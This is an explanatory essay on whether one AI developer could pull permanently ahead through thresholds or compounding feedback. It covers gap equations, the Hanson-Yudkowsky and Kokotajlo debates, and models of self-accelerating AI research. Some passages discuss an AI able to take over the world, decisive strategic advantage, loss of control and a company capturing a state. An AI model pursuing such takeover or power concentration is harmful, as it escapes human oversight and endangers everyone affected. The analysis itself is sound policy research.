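# Thresholds and compounding: how one AI developer could pull ahead of the rest

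## What it means for a lead to come from a threshold or from compounding

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose AI models are among or close to the most capable in existence at a given time, counting models that no one outside the company that built them can use. These companies compete for customers, money and researchers, and one of them is usually somewhat ahead. People in AI policy have long argued about whether such a lead could grow until the others could not realistically catch up.

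People who think one AI developer could pull ahead of the rest could have two different processes in mind. In a threshold dynamic, a developer is first to reach a point at which its models' abilities, or its rate of progress, jump. The usual candidate is the automation of AI research, because once models can do most of the work of the people who build them, the next model might arrive far sooner. In a compounding dynamic, being ahead raises the leader's later rate of progress relative to its followers', without any such jump. A developer that is modestly ahead earns more, hires more easily and has better tools for its own research, so its next advance comes a little sooner than its rival's.

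Thresholds and compounding overlap, because compounding has a tipping point of its own. A lead grows only when the benefits of being ahead exceed everything that helps rivals catch up, and it shrinks when they fall short. Writers also often combine the two ideas. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first developer or state to automate AI research will turn even a small lead into one nobody can overcome. Automating AI research is the threshold in this account. The further claim that a small lead then becomes unbeatable is about compounding and needs separate evidence.

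### What goes into a model

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model, and getting more of it requires chips, buildings and electricity. Algorithms are the methods by which the model learns, and data are the text, code, images and practice problems it learns from. The remaining input is staff. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and a single training run can take three months or more.

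Chan and colleagues group data, algorithms, code and working methods together as software, and separate them from hardware because software improvements take effect faster. A developer can use a better model for its own research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Much of the concern about abrupt acceleration is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by AI doing AI research while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed.

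The inputs also differ in how easily they spread to other developers. An engineer who changes jobs can take knowledge of an algorithm along, but not a data centre. Diffusion is the spread of a leader's advances to others, through publication, staff moves, imitation, theft or distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so acquires some of the same abilities cheaply.

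### Lag and gap

A lead can be measured as a lag or as a gap. The lag is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The gap is the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's at one moment, or the natural logarithm of that ratio. A follower whose software is half as efficient as the leader's faces a gap of 2, or 0.69 in logarithms. If the follower's efficiency doubles every six months, its lag is six months.

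The two measures are interchangeable when the pace is constant, but not when it changes. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo confused them, and his argument failed as a result. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that gradual AI progress could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. He later restated the argument as the claim that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during a fast but continuous transition, and that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years.

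Kokotajlo withdrew the second step in his own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The review uses a toy model in which projects discover ideas at a rate proportional to the number of ideas they already have access to. If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader's surplus of ideas grows but its lead in time does not. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them increases, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from discoveries open to everyone, those discoveries act like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. If everybody innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

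Kokotajlo counts the surplus of ideas as a difference, so 100 ideas against 10 is a lead of 90. When both sides grow at the same percentage rate, this difference widens but the ratio between them stays the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes the same point about national economies, which keep their relative sizes if they grow at the same exponential rate. Stating the gap as a ratio avoids mistaking equal percentage growth for divergence.

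Whether a lead, measured as a ratio, grows or shrinks depends on what is compared. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether frontier models will outstrip what a developer on a small fixed budget can build. The gap shrinks on validation loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but on other measures the frontier models extend their lead forever. Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in a short essay, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that efficiency gains can close a gap in capability while leaving gaps in deployment and computing infrastructure open. Outsiders mostly see released models, so measures of capability and deployment can both miss a lead that exists only inside a company.

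### Three things called a threshold

The word "threshold" has at least three uses in this debate. In "threshold dynamic", it means a level of capability at which a model suddenly gains a new ability or its developer's progress suddenly speeds up.

"Threshold" can also mean a tipping point, the strength of feedback at which a self-reinforcing process starts to outpace whatever damps it. An epidemic, for example, grows when each case causes more than one further case, however many people are ill at the time. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research and finds that research need not cross the threshold at any particular level of model capability. Rapid progress doesn't prove that research has crossed it, since money and computing power can speed up research that isn't self-reinforcing.

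The third use is for a trigger, a fixed line in a law or company policy that brings duties or restrictions when crossed. The line might be an amount of training compute, a dangerous ability, a rate of progress or a level of revenue. Amadori and colleagues cite biological and cyber weapons as red lines in AI companies' voluntary commitments. People choose where to put a trigger and may try to place it just below a suspected jump, but there may be no jump or tipping point anywhere near it.

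### How fast a gap grows

A single equation is enough to describe compounding in its simplest form. Let G be the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Then

dG/dt = kG, which gives G(t) = G(0) × e^(kt).

The constant k is the gap growth rate, the yearly rate at which the gap changes because of its own size. G halves every 2.8 years at k = −0.25 a year and doubles every 1.4 years at k = +0.5. Because G is a logarithm, each doubling squares the capability ratio, so a ratio of 2 becomes 4 after one doubling and 16 after two.

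k can be thought of as the advantages of being ahead minus the losses to diffusion. Kokotajlo's review lists several advantages: talent and investment flow to the known leader, more users supply more data, and large companies lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. Diffusion happens through leaks, spying, departing staff and the commercial pressure to sell an innovation instead of hoarding it. Suppose the advantages add 0.20 a year and diffusion takes away 0.25. Then k is −0.05 and the gap slowly closes. If the leader stops publishing and diffusion falls to 0.10, k becomes +0.10 and the gap, measured in logarithms, starts to widen, doubling about every seven years. The tipping point at k = 0 is a property of the competition between developers. It can be crossed without any model gaining an ability, so a test of any one model would miss it.

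A gap between developers can also narrow because of diminishing returns. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, show this with a model of developers competing for rank, in which the same investment can improve a laggard's performance more than the leader's. In data from LM Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, they find that developers improve more in the categories where they trail and that the top of the ranking grows more crowded. They do not estimate k, but a gap that shrinks this way would correspond to a negative k.

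One limitation of the equation is that k stays constant however large the gap becomes. Sytsma (2026) uses an equation of this form in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the full RAND report behind his essay, as one part of a larger model of two competing economies. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing endlessly. He uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower cannot restore balance, so a large lead alone does not qualify.

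The equation also doesn't explain where a lead comes from. If G is zero, it stays at zero whatever the value of k, so something else has to open the gap. A threshold crossing could do that.

### Two developers, three months apart

Suppose two developers each double their software efficiency every six months, and the follower is three months behind. Three months is half a doubling, so the leader's efficiency is the square root of 2, or 1.41, times the follower's. The leader then crosses a threshold that makes its progress four times faster, so its efficiency doubles every six weeks. The follower continues at the old pace and reaches the same threshold three months later. By then the leader's efficiency has doubled twice more and is 4 times the follower's.

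From that day both developers double every six weeks, and the ratio stays at 4. The follower is still three months behind, but a three-month lag now produces a larger ratio because both developers are growing faster.

Compounding reaches the same ratio more slowly. If the ratio again starts at 1.41, with no jump and k = 0.5, it reaches 2 after 1.4 years and 4 after 2.8. If the follower keeps doubling every six months, the leader's doubling time only has to shorten from 5.3 months to 4 over those 2.8 years, which would be easy to overlook in a noisy series of model releases. But the ratio keeps growing, to 16 after 4.2 years and 256 after 5.5.

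The table compares these two cases with three variations. Every row starts with a ratio of 1.41 and a lag of three months. In the last two rows, the follower doubles every six months throughout.

| What happens | Ratio after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2.8 years | Lag after 2.8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader speeds up fourfold; follower does the same on reaching the same point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 months |
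| Leader speeds up fourfold; the method spreads to the follower the same day | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | About 3 weeks |
| Leader speeds up fourfold; follower never does | 4 | About 90 | Over 100,000 | More than 8 years |
| No speed-up; k = +0.5 | 1.48 | 1.77 | 4 | 12 months |
| No speed-up; k = −0.25 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 6 weeks |

Two of the rows have a ratio of 4 at 2.8 years, but the follower is three months behind after the jump, while after compounding it is a year behind and the gap is growing.

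All of these numbers are illustrative. Sytsma takes the six-month doubling and the fourfold speed-up from earlier work on automated AI research and uses them to derive 0.5, the highest value of k that he simulates. The lowest is −0.30. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after diffusion, so 0.5 is a guess about the upper end, not an observed value. The third row extends the arithmetic far past the point where a constant pace is believable. The example is also about efficiency, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes from capability. Greater efficiency means more research output per unit of compute on tasks AI already performs, while greater capability means AI can perform a larger share of the tasks. A leader with four times the efficiency can do the same work with a quarter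 of the compute, but its models can't necessarily do anything the follower's can't.

Whatever the numbers, one speed-up enlarges a gap only once. The gap keeps growing afterwards only if the lead speeds up the leader's further progress or something stops the follower from crossing the same threshold. A follower might lack the chips, or the leader might use its temporary advantage to lobby for rules that keep others out. Without either condition, diffusion can undo the gain. At k = −0.25, a ratio of 4 falls back to 2 in 2.8 years, while at k = +0.5 it grows to 16 in half that time. A threshold can therefore create the lead that compounding then enlarges, but a theory of lasting dominance that begins with a jump still depends on the sign of k.

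Steady acceleration is harder to classify. If progress gets faster as capability rises, the leader is always further up the same curve and moving faster than the follower. Forethought argues that under such growth an initial economic lead keeps getting bigger. This can happen even if the lag stays at three months. At the original pace, those three months contain half a doubling. At four times the pace they contain two doublings, and at ten times the pace they contain five, which puts the leader ahead by a factor of 32. The leader passes through a long series of small jumps, each a little before the follower, and the gap compounds even though neither developer does anything to the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner's remark, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" also makes sense in this scenario. The lead need not grow in months, but the amount of research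 done in each month must grow, which requires the acceleration to continue well after the first crossing.

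## Arguments from the history of technology

No AI developer has yet pulled permanently ahead of the others, so for most of this debate people have relied on comparisons with older inventions. They have looked for groups that improved their own tools until they surpassed everyone else, and for reasons why groups that improved their own tools usually didn't get that far.

### One project against the world

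The idea of a runaway lead goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors, and argued that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

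Good compared machines with people, and his argument leaves open what happens when several laboratories are building such machines a few months apart. That depends on how long the intelligence explosion lasts. Haggstrom (2013), summarising Yudkowsky's position, describes a spiral that within weeks or perhaps even hours produces an AI able to take over the world. If the whole process takes three weeks and the runner-up is three months behind, the leader finishes before its rival begins. If it takes ten years, both go through most of it at the same time. The first case makes it easier for the leader to gain the decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014).

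Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that a single project could get that far alone. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints their posts. Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He grants that tools help to improve other tools, but argues that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

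The closest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team did this for years. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, most of which the rest of the world took decades to adopt. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

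Yudkowsky answered by asking how Engelbart's case differed from those in which something did take over the world, such as human brains. He did not count farming or industry among them. Hanson accepted that outcomes had sometimes been very unequal, since our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely mainly because information leaked more easily.

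Hanson listed conditions that make the best competitor much better than the rest, such as earlier wins that help bring later ones and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. He also listed conditions that narrow the gap, such as leaks, shared standards and firms' need for one another's inputs. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why brains had succeeded and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools.

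So both accepted that compounding exists but disagreed about how strong it would be inside one AI project. Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about its strength. His tools made people somewhat faster at building tools, but people still did the building. His team also lost its funding, so its failure may reflect a lack of money as well as weak feedback.

### Fast for the world, or fast for one project

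A decade later, the debate had moved to whether progress would be continuous. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it probably would, because a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself. Somebody would therefore build the slightly worse version first, so the first human-level AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, and many rivals would be close behind.

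Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a test to make the disagreement precise. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming economic importance. It counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. "Slow" is relative here, since an economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year.

A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, shows how close slow and fast takeoffs can be. Suppose AI can do the same work as people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to 100% of human output,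 and with a little human growth the economy had already more than doubled. This takeoff only just counts as slow, because a four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would double in a year that began with AI output at only an eighth of human output, and no four-year doubling would have come first. The commenter had once given a fast takeoff a 30% chance and now put it at 40–50%.

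Kokotajlo, in a page for the research group AI Impacts, looked for historical cases that would count as fast by the same standard, with the periods lengthened to suit older economies. A case passes if output doubled in some period before it had doubled in a period four times as long. The start of farming around 9000 BC seems to pass, since a doubling in the preceding 24,000 years looks unlikely, though the records are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 come close. World output doubled in those centuries and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before them, but it had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

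Farming is a difficult case for both camps. It was probably a jump by Christiano's test, but Hanson also cites it as an innovation whose winners didn't pull very far ahead of the rest. The world's growth rate can evidently jump without giving any one group a runaway lead. It may also be possible for one group to gain a runaway lead without such a jump, and Kokotajlo's own argument concerns this possibility.

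### A decisive lead without a jump

In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo granted Christiano's picture of the future, which he paraphrased as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then tried to show that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage anyway.

He began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He guessed that if the Germany of 1939 had been sent back to 1910, it would have outmatched the entire world by about 400 points on the chess rating scale, enough to win roughly nine times in ten. A thirty-year technological lead would therefore have been decisive at several moments since industrialisation. He divided those thirty years by the speed-up to get his figure of 0.3 to 3 years.

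Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so Kokotajlo still had to show that a project could keep one. He expected the leading companies to keep their innovations secret while continuing to use everyone else's published research. He saw no reason for spying and leaking to speed up tenfold along with the technology, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, but a whole economy leaks more than a company does. He also didn't expect the need for revenue to force companies to reveal their secrets, since DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit at that time and survived on its parent company's money. He estimated at least a 30% chance that, in a gradual takeoff, some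 AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo conceded that he had confused the leader's lead in ideas with its lead in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the ideas available to the leader are secret and its rivals know the rest. If public knowledge doubles every 20 years, the rivals need about three years to reach the leader's present position. If it doubles every two years, they need less than four months. Progress that is ten times faster therefore shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has by a factor of ten, so the project's prospects don't improve.

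Kokotajlo wrote that holding a three-year lead all the way through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. In the discussion below the review, he went further and said that the core argument led to something close to the opposite conclusion, at least to the extent that progress is spread over many projects.

Kokotajlo still thought the lead would probably be decisive if a project could keep it. He also thought a decisive advantage would be likely if 30% of the strategically relevant research happened inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the example above, raising the secret share from 10% to 30% lengthens the lead from under four months to about a year. Concentration therefore helps a great deal, but whether a year would be decisive is another guess. The conclusion also depends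 on an open question, raised by one reader, of whether power over others comes from the surplus of ideas rather than the lead in months. Kokotajlo answered that it might, and that a model built on ideas would probably be better than his.

### What a hoarder gives up

Christiano had raised a different objection to the 2019 post, which would hold even if the arithmetic had been right. A project needs chips, energy, data and other people's private inventions, and it gets them by trading. A company that sells its inventions can spend the proceeds on inventing more, while one that hoards them depends on its investors to keep funding it. In an economy that is growing very fast, investors who seemed rich at the start may be poor a few years later compared with the owners of companies that sold their technology.

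Hanson's list includes a general version of the same mechanism. When firms need inputs from one another, suppliers share in the winner's gains. A developer that wants to stay far ahead must either pay its suppliers well or build its own chips and power plants, and both are expensive.

Kokotajlo replied that this holds only in the long run. Companies can operate for years on outside money, and investors might well fund a project that looked close to human-level AI. A government could also tax the whole AI economy and spend the money on a secret project, whose budget would grow with the economy. Christiano accepted a version of this last point, agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time it took. He did not extend this to companies, because one company could own more computing power than everyone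 else combined only if it already accounted for a large share of the world's spending.

The trade objection works well against total secrecy, but a company can keep the workings of an invention secret and still earn revenue by selling the use of it. Google has long done this with its search engine, and AI developers do it when they let customers query a model without revealing its internal workings. Christiano answered that a company with products that good could take over the world just by selling them, without hoarding anything. Kokotajlo doubted this because he thought the company would attract so much attention long before then that someone would nationalise, tax or copy it.

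By then the two were arguing less about technology than about what governments would tolerate. Kokotajlo later answered that a company needn't fight a state if it can capture one through lobbying and "some skullduggery", helped by its own technology.

### Who holds these positions now

Amadori and colleagues sort current opinion into three doctrines. They document the dominance doctrine largely with statements from people who build AI or used to. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. Anthropic claimed in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Unlike most forecasts in this debate, this one includes specific dates, but it comes from a document written to raise money. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone possesses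 superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Their second group, which includes Yudkowsky, largely shares these expectations about speed but thinks nobody will be able to control the result, so no developer or state becomes dominant. The third and most varied group expects AI to replace much human labour without giving anyone a weapon that defeats everybody else. Many experts hedge among these three views.

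*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the fullest recent case against a decisive lead, though it is more about rivalry between states than between companies. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work, and it divides AI capability into numbered levels. A decisive advantage may require a lead of fifteen levels, in which case reaching any particular level first would do little to secure one. People who want to race seem to assume instead that, at some level, being one level ahead is enough.

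They then give reasons why so large a lead would be hard to build. Followers can distil the leader's models or steal them. AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level withstands the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. A rival that believes it is about to lose permanently may resort to sabotage or even missiles. They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and consider it rather unlikely that AI will quickly lead to military dominance, since military power still depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

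Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't deny that an intelligence explosion could quickly open a wide gap, but they argue that it would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI, and a developer that lost control would have no advantage to use. They say that none of this is conclusive and that it should only modestly lower the expected benefit of racing, partly because AI could help improve security.

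Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, still worries about concentration of power. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines one to five companies, each running perhaps a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. This could happen without one company beating the others. He also reports that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated those companies. If they are right, the companies have less of the secrecy on which his 2019 argument relied. According to Lawfare, his recent policy roadmap, "AI 2040", describes the United States and China being extremely open with each other about AI research, to prevent a race.

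### How far the comparisons reach

All of these writers' conclusions depend heavily on the cases they chose. Hanson's three bursts of growth are the ones large enough to show up in world output. A burst that made one workshop or one army unbeatable for ten years would not appear in that data. Kokotajlo picked warships and empires, where superiority is unusually decisive and easy to see afterwards. Engelbart is memorable because he was right about so much, and nobody has counted the forgotten teams with similar plans. Three bursts, or one failed laboratory, are too few to estimate a probability for the next case.

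Most of the military examples also involve states, which are much larger than companies. A project that spends a billion dollars a year, about what DeepMind was losing when Kokotajlo first wrote, is roughly a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. A company a hundred times larger would still need about ten doublings. Examples that begin with a great power leave out nearly all of that growth, which is the part that most needs explaining.

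Kokotajlo answered objections about size with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of its wealth and soldiers and ruled it three years later. Small groups do sometimes take over large societies, but local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped Cortés, so his success can't be credited to a technological lead alone. By contrast, circumstances would have worked against the Germany of 1939 if it had been transported to 1910. The industry of the time could hardly have supplied the fuel and steel its tanks needed, so its thirty-year lead might have lasted only months.

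Historical cases are more useful for finding mechanisms than for measuring them. Britain's machinery secrets and the secrets behind the Soviet bomb both got out, at very different speeds, and the work of Engelbart's team shows that a set of self-improving tools can stall. None of these cases settles what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2008, because people did the inventing in all of them. No precedent shows how much faster research goes when the tool does part of it, or whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

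## Mathematical models of AI research that speeds itself up

Economists' models of how AI research could speed itself up differ in detail, but they share two opposing effects. Better AI raises the output of AI research, while each discovery uses up one of the easier ideas and so makes the next one harder to find. Progress speeds itself up only if an improvement raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement, and the tipping point is where the two effects cancel.

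### Returns to research effort

Much of the later work builds on Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which Sytsma's RAND report also uses. Eth and Davidson imagine AI systems that can do every part of AI research without people. Soon after building such systems, a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would jump. Good had assumed that an explosion would follow. Eth and Davidson asked whether progress would keep accelerating after the jump if the developer had no new hardware.

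Eth and Davidson estimated the returns to research effort, or r, by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. The value of r is the ratio of the first growth rate to the second. When r is 1, software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They concluded that r is probably above 1.

The number 1 matters because, once AI does all the research, the efficiency of the software determines how many AI researchers a developer can run on its chips. Suppose r is 1.2 and extra researchers never get in one another's way. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 1.8 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes only 89% as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about two. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.4 times as much research as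 the one before and 19% more time, so progress gradually slows.

In the first case, the doublings shorten so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many fit into 55 months. This is why the process is called an "explosion", although some physical limit would stop it. At an r of 1.9, the same series would take less than two years.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli collects several, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, all with wide margins of error. The last comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's estimates that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed constant and nothing else slowed progress.

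All these estimates come from years when people did the research and their computing power grew rapidly. Applying them to AIs doing research on a fixed stock of chips is a large extrapolation.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Eth and Davidson's calculation starts after AI has taken over all of the research. Burtsev drops this assumption and models research that people and AI do together. His counterpart to an epidemic's reproduction number is

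R = (fraction of the gain passed on × recursive gain) ÷ hardening of the frontier.

The recursive gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity if nothing limited its effect. Only a fraction of this gain reaches the next model, because some AI-generated ideas fail evaluation and others wait for human review or a free slot to run an experiment. Hardening is the rate at which research becomes less productive as capability rises. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

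Burtsev measures capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of what present methods can achieve. In one of his scenarios, a step of 0.01 up the scale could at first raise research productivity by 3%. Half of that gain, 1.5%, takes effect, while the same step makes further progress 2% harder. R, the ratio of the two, is therefore 0.75.

As the models improve, more of the gain gets through. R passes 1 when capability is about 0.11, peaks near 1.06, and falls below 1 again when capability is about 0.30, because hardening then offsets the gain. Burtsev puts AGI at 0.5, so in this scenario the self-amplifying phase ends well before AGI. If the recursive gain is five times as strong, R starts at 3.75 and stays above 1 until capability reaches 0.87, past the 0.8 at which he puts superintelligence. If the gain is a sixth as strong as in the original scenario, R never gets above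 0.18. The same level of capability can therefore lie on either side of the tipping point, depending on how well the research process turns better models into further progress.

Spending more money speeds up progress but doesn't by itself change R. A developer that doubles its research effort gets the benefits of feedback twice as fast but also uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, so the ratio stays the same. The richest developer therefore isn't necessarily the closest to the tipping point, though money can raise R indirectly, for instance by buying enough computing power to test AI-generated ideas that would otherwise go to waste.

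People also might not notice the crossing. With Burtsev's starting values, a half-year development cycle and an R of 1.05, the effect of an extra improvement grows by only about 0.4% a year, which no benchmark could distinguish from ordinary progress. Even when R is high, the length of the cycle limits how fast the effect can grow. If R is 2 and a gain takes six months to return in a better model, its effect can't double faster than every six months, whatever the developer spends.

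Burtsev simulated five cases that differ only in the strength of the recursive gain.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

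Stronger feedback brings the arrival of superintelligence forward much more than the arrival of AGI. In the weak case, a follower one year behind would still reach AGI well before the leader reached superintelligence, but in the rapid case the leader would reach superintelligence first. Feedback also speeds up progress below the tipping point. In the smooth-scaling case, superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback, even though R stays under 1 throughout.

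These numbers are assumptions, not forecasts. Without feedback, AGI would arrive in 2050, a date Burtsev chose to roughly match expert surveys. He picked the remaining values to produce different kinds of behaviour. Nobody has directly measured the recursive gain, the fraction passed on or the hardening. He also assumes a fixed limit to what present methods can achieve, which guarantees that self-amplification eventually ends. A new kind of AI model could raise that limit and restart self-amplification.

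### Several developers at once

Developers also learn from one another, and Burtsev extends the reproduction number to cover this. He arranges the feedback in a matrix with one row and one column for each developer. The diagonal entries give each developer's feedback on its own research, and the other entries give the transfer between developers. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which each round of feedback eventually multiplies the whole set of gains. If it is above 1, the industry as a whole amplifies its own progress.

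Suppose two developers each have a feedback of 0.7 from their own work, and the transfer between them is 0.4 in each direction. Neither is self-amplifying alone, because its gains shrink each round. But if both make an advance of 1, each gets back 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, or 1.1 in total. The next round gives 1.21, and so on. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, so the pair is self-amplifying.

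However, the gap between the two developers can close even when the industry is past its tipping point. Suppose the first developer makes an advance of 1 and the second makes none. After one round they have 0.7 and 0.4, and after two rounds they have 0.65 and 0.56. The total grows by 10% a round, while the gap falls from 1 to 0.3 and then to 0.09.

If the first developer stops sharing but still learns from the second, gains no longer circulate between them and the eigenvalue drops back to 0.7. An advance by the first developer then loses 30% of its effect each round and the second developer gets none of it, so the lead shrinks by 30% a round instead of 70%. Secrecy therefore protects the lead but slows both developers' progress. For the gap to widen by feedback alone, the first developer's own reproduction number would have to exceed 1.

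Burtsev's simulations show the same trade-off with three participants. In his closed scenario, the leading laboratory starts exactly at the tipping point, the other two start below it, and they share little. Their capabilities gradually diverge. The leader reaches AGI after 10.4 years and superintelligence 6.1 years later. In the open scenario, every developer starts below the tipping point, but they share a lot. The first to reach AGI does so after 9.75 years and needs only 2.8 more to reach superintelligence, even though every developer puts in 20% less research effort and has longer development cycles. In a third scenario, rival blocs of states spend more but share less. They reach AGI soonest, after 9.0 years, but then take longer than the open developers to reach superintelligence.

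Burtsev chose how strong the transfers would be, so the simulations can't show that openness really speeds up research this much. An open industry might also invest less than he assumes, because companies would have more trouble profiting from their discoveries.

### Capability and efficiency

A single measure of AI progress can hide the difference between capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform) and efficiency (its output per unit of compute on those tasks). The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His alternative divides research into many tasks, all of which must be done, and tracks capability and efficiency separately.

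A software intelligence explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with almost no compute, but the tasks people still have to do limit progress. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same chips over a growing number of tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research effort, and the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

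Averaging several sources, Tadepalli estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff at frontier companies have grown about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives returns to research effort of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress going at a constant rate.

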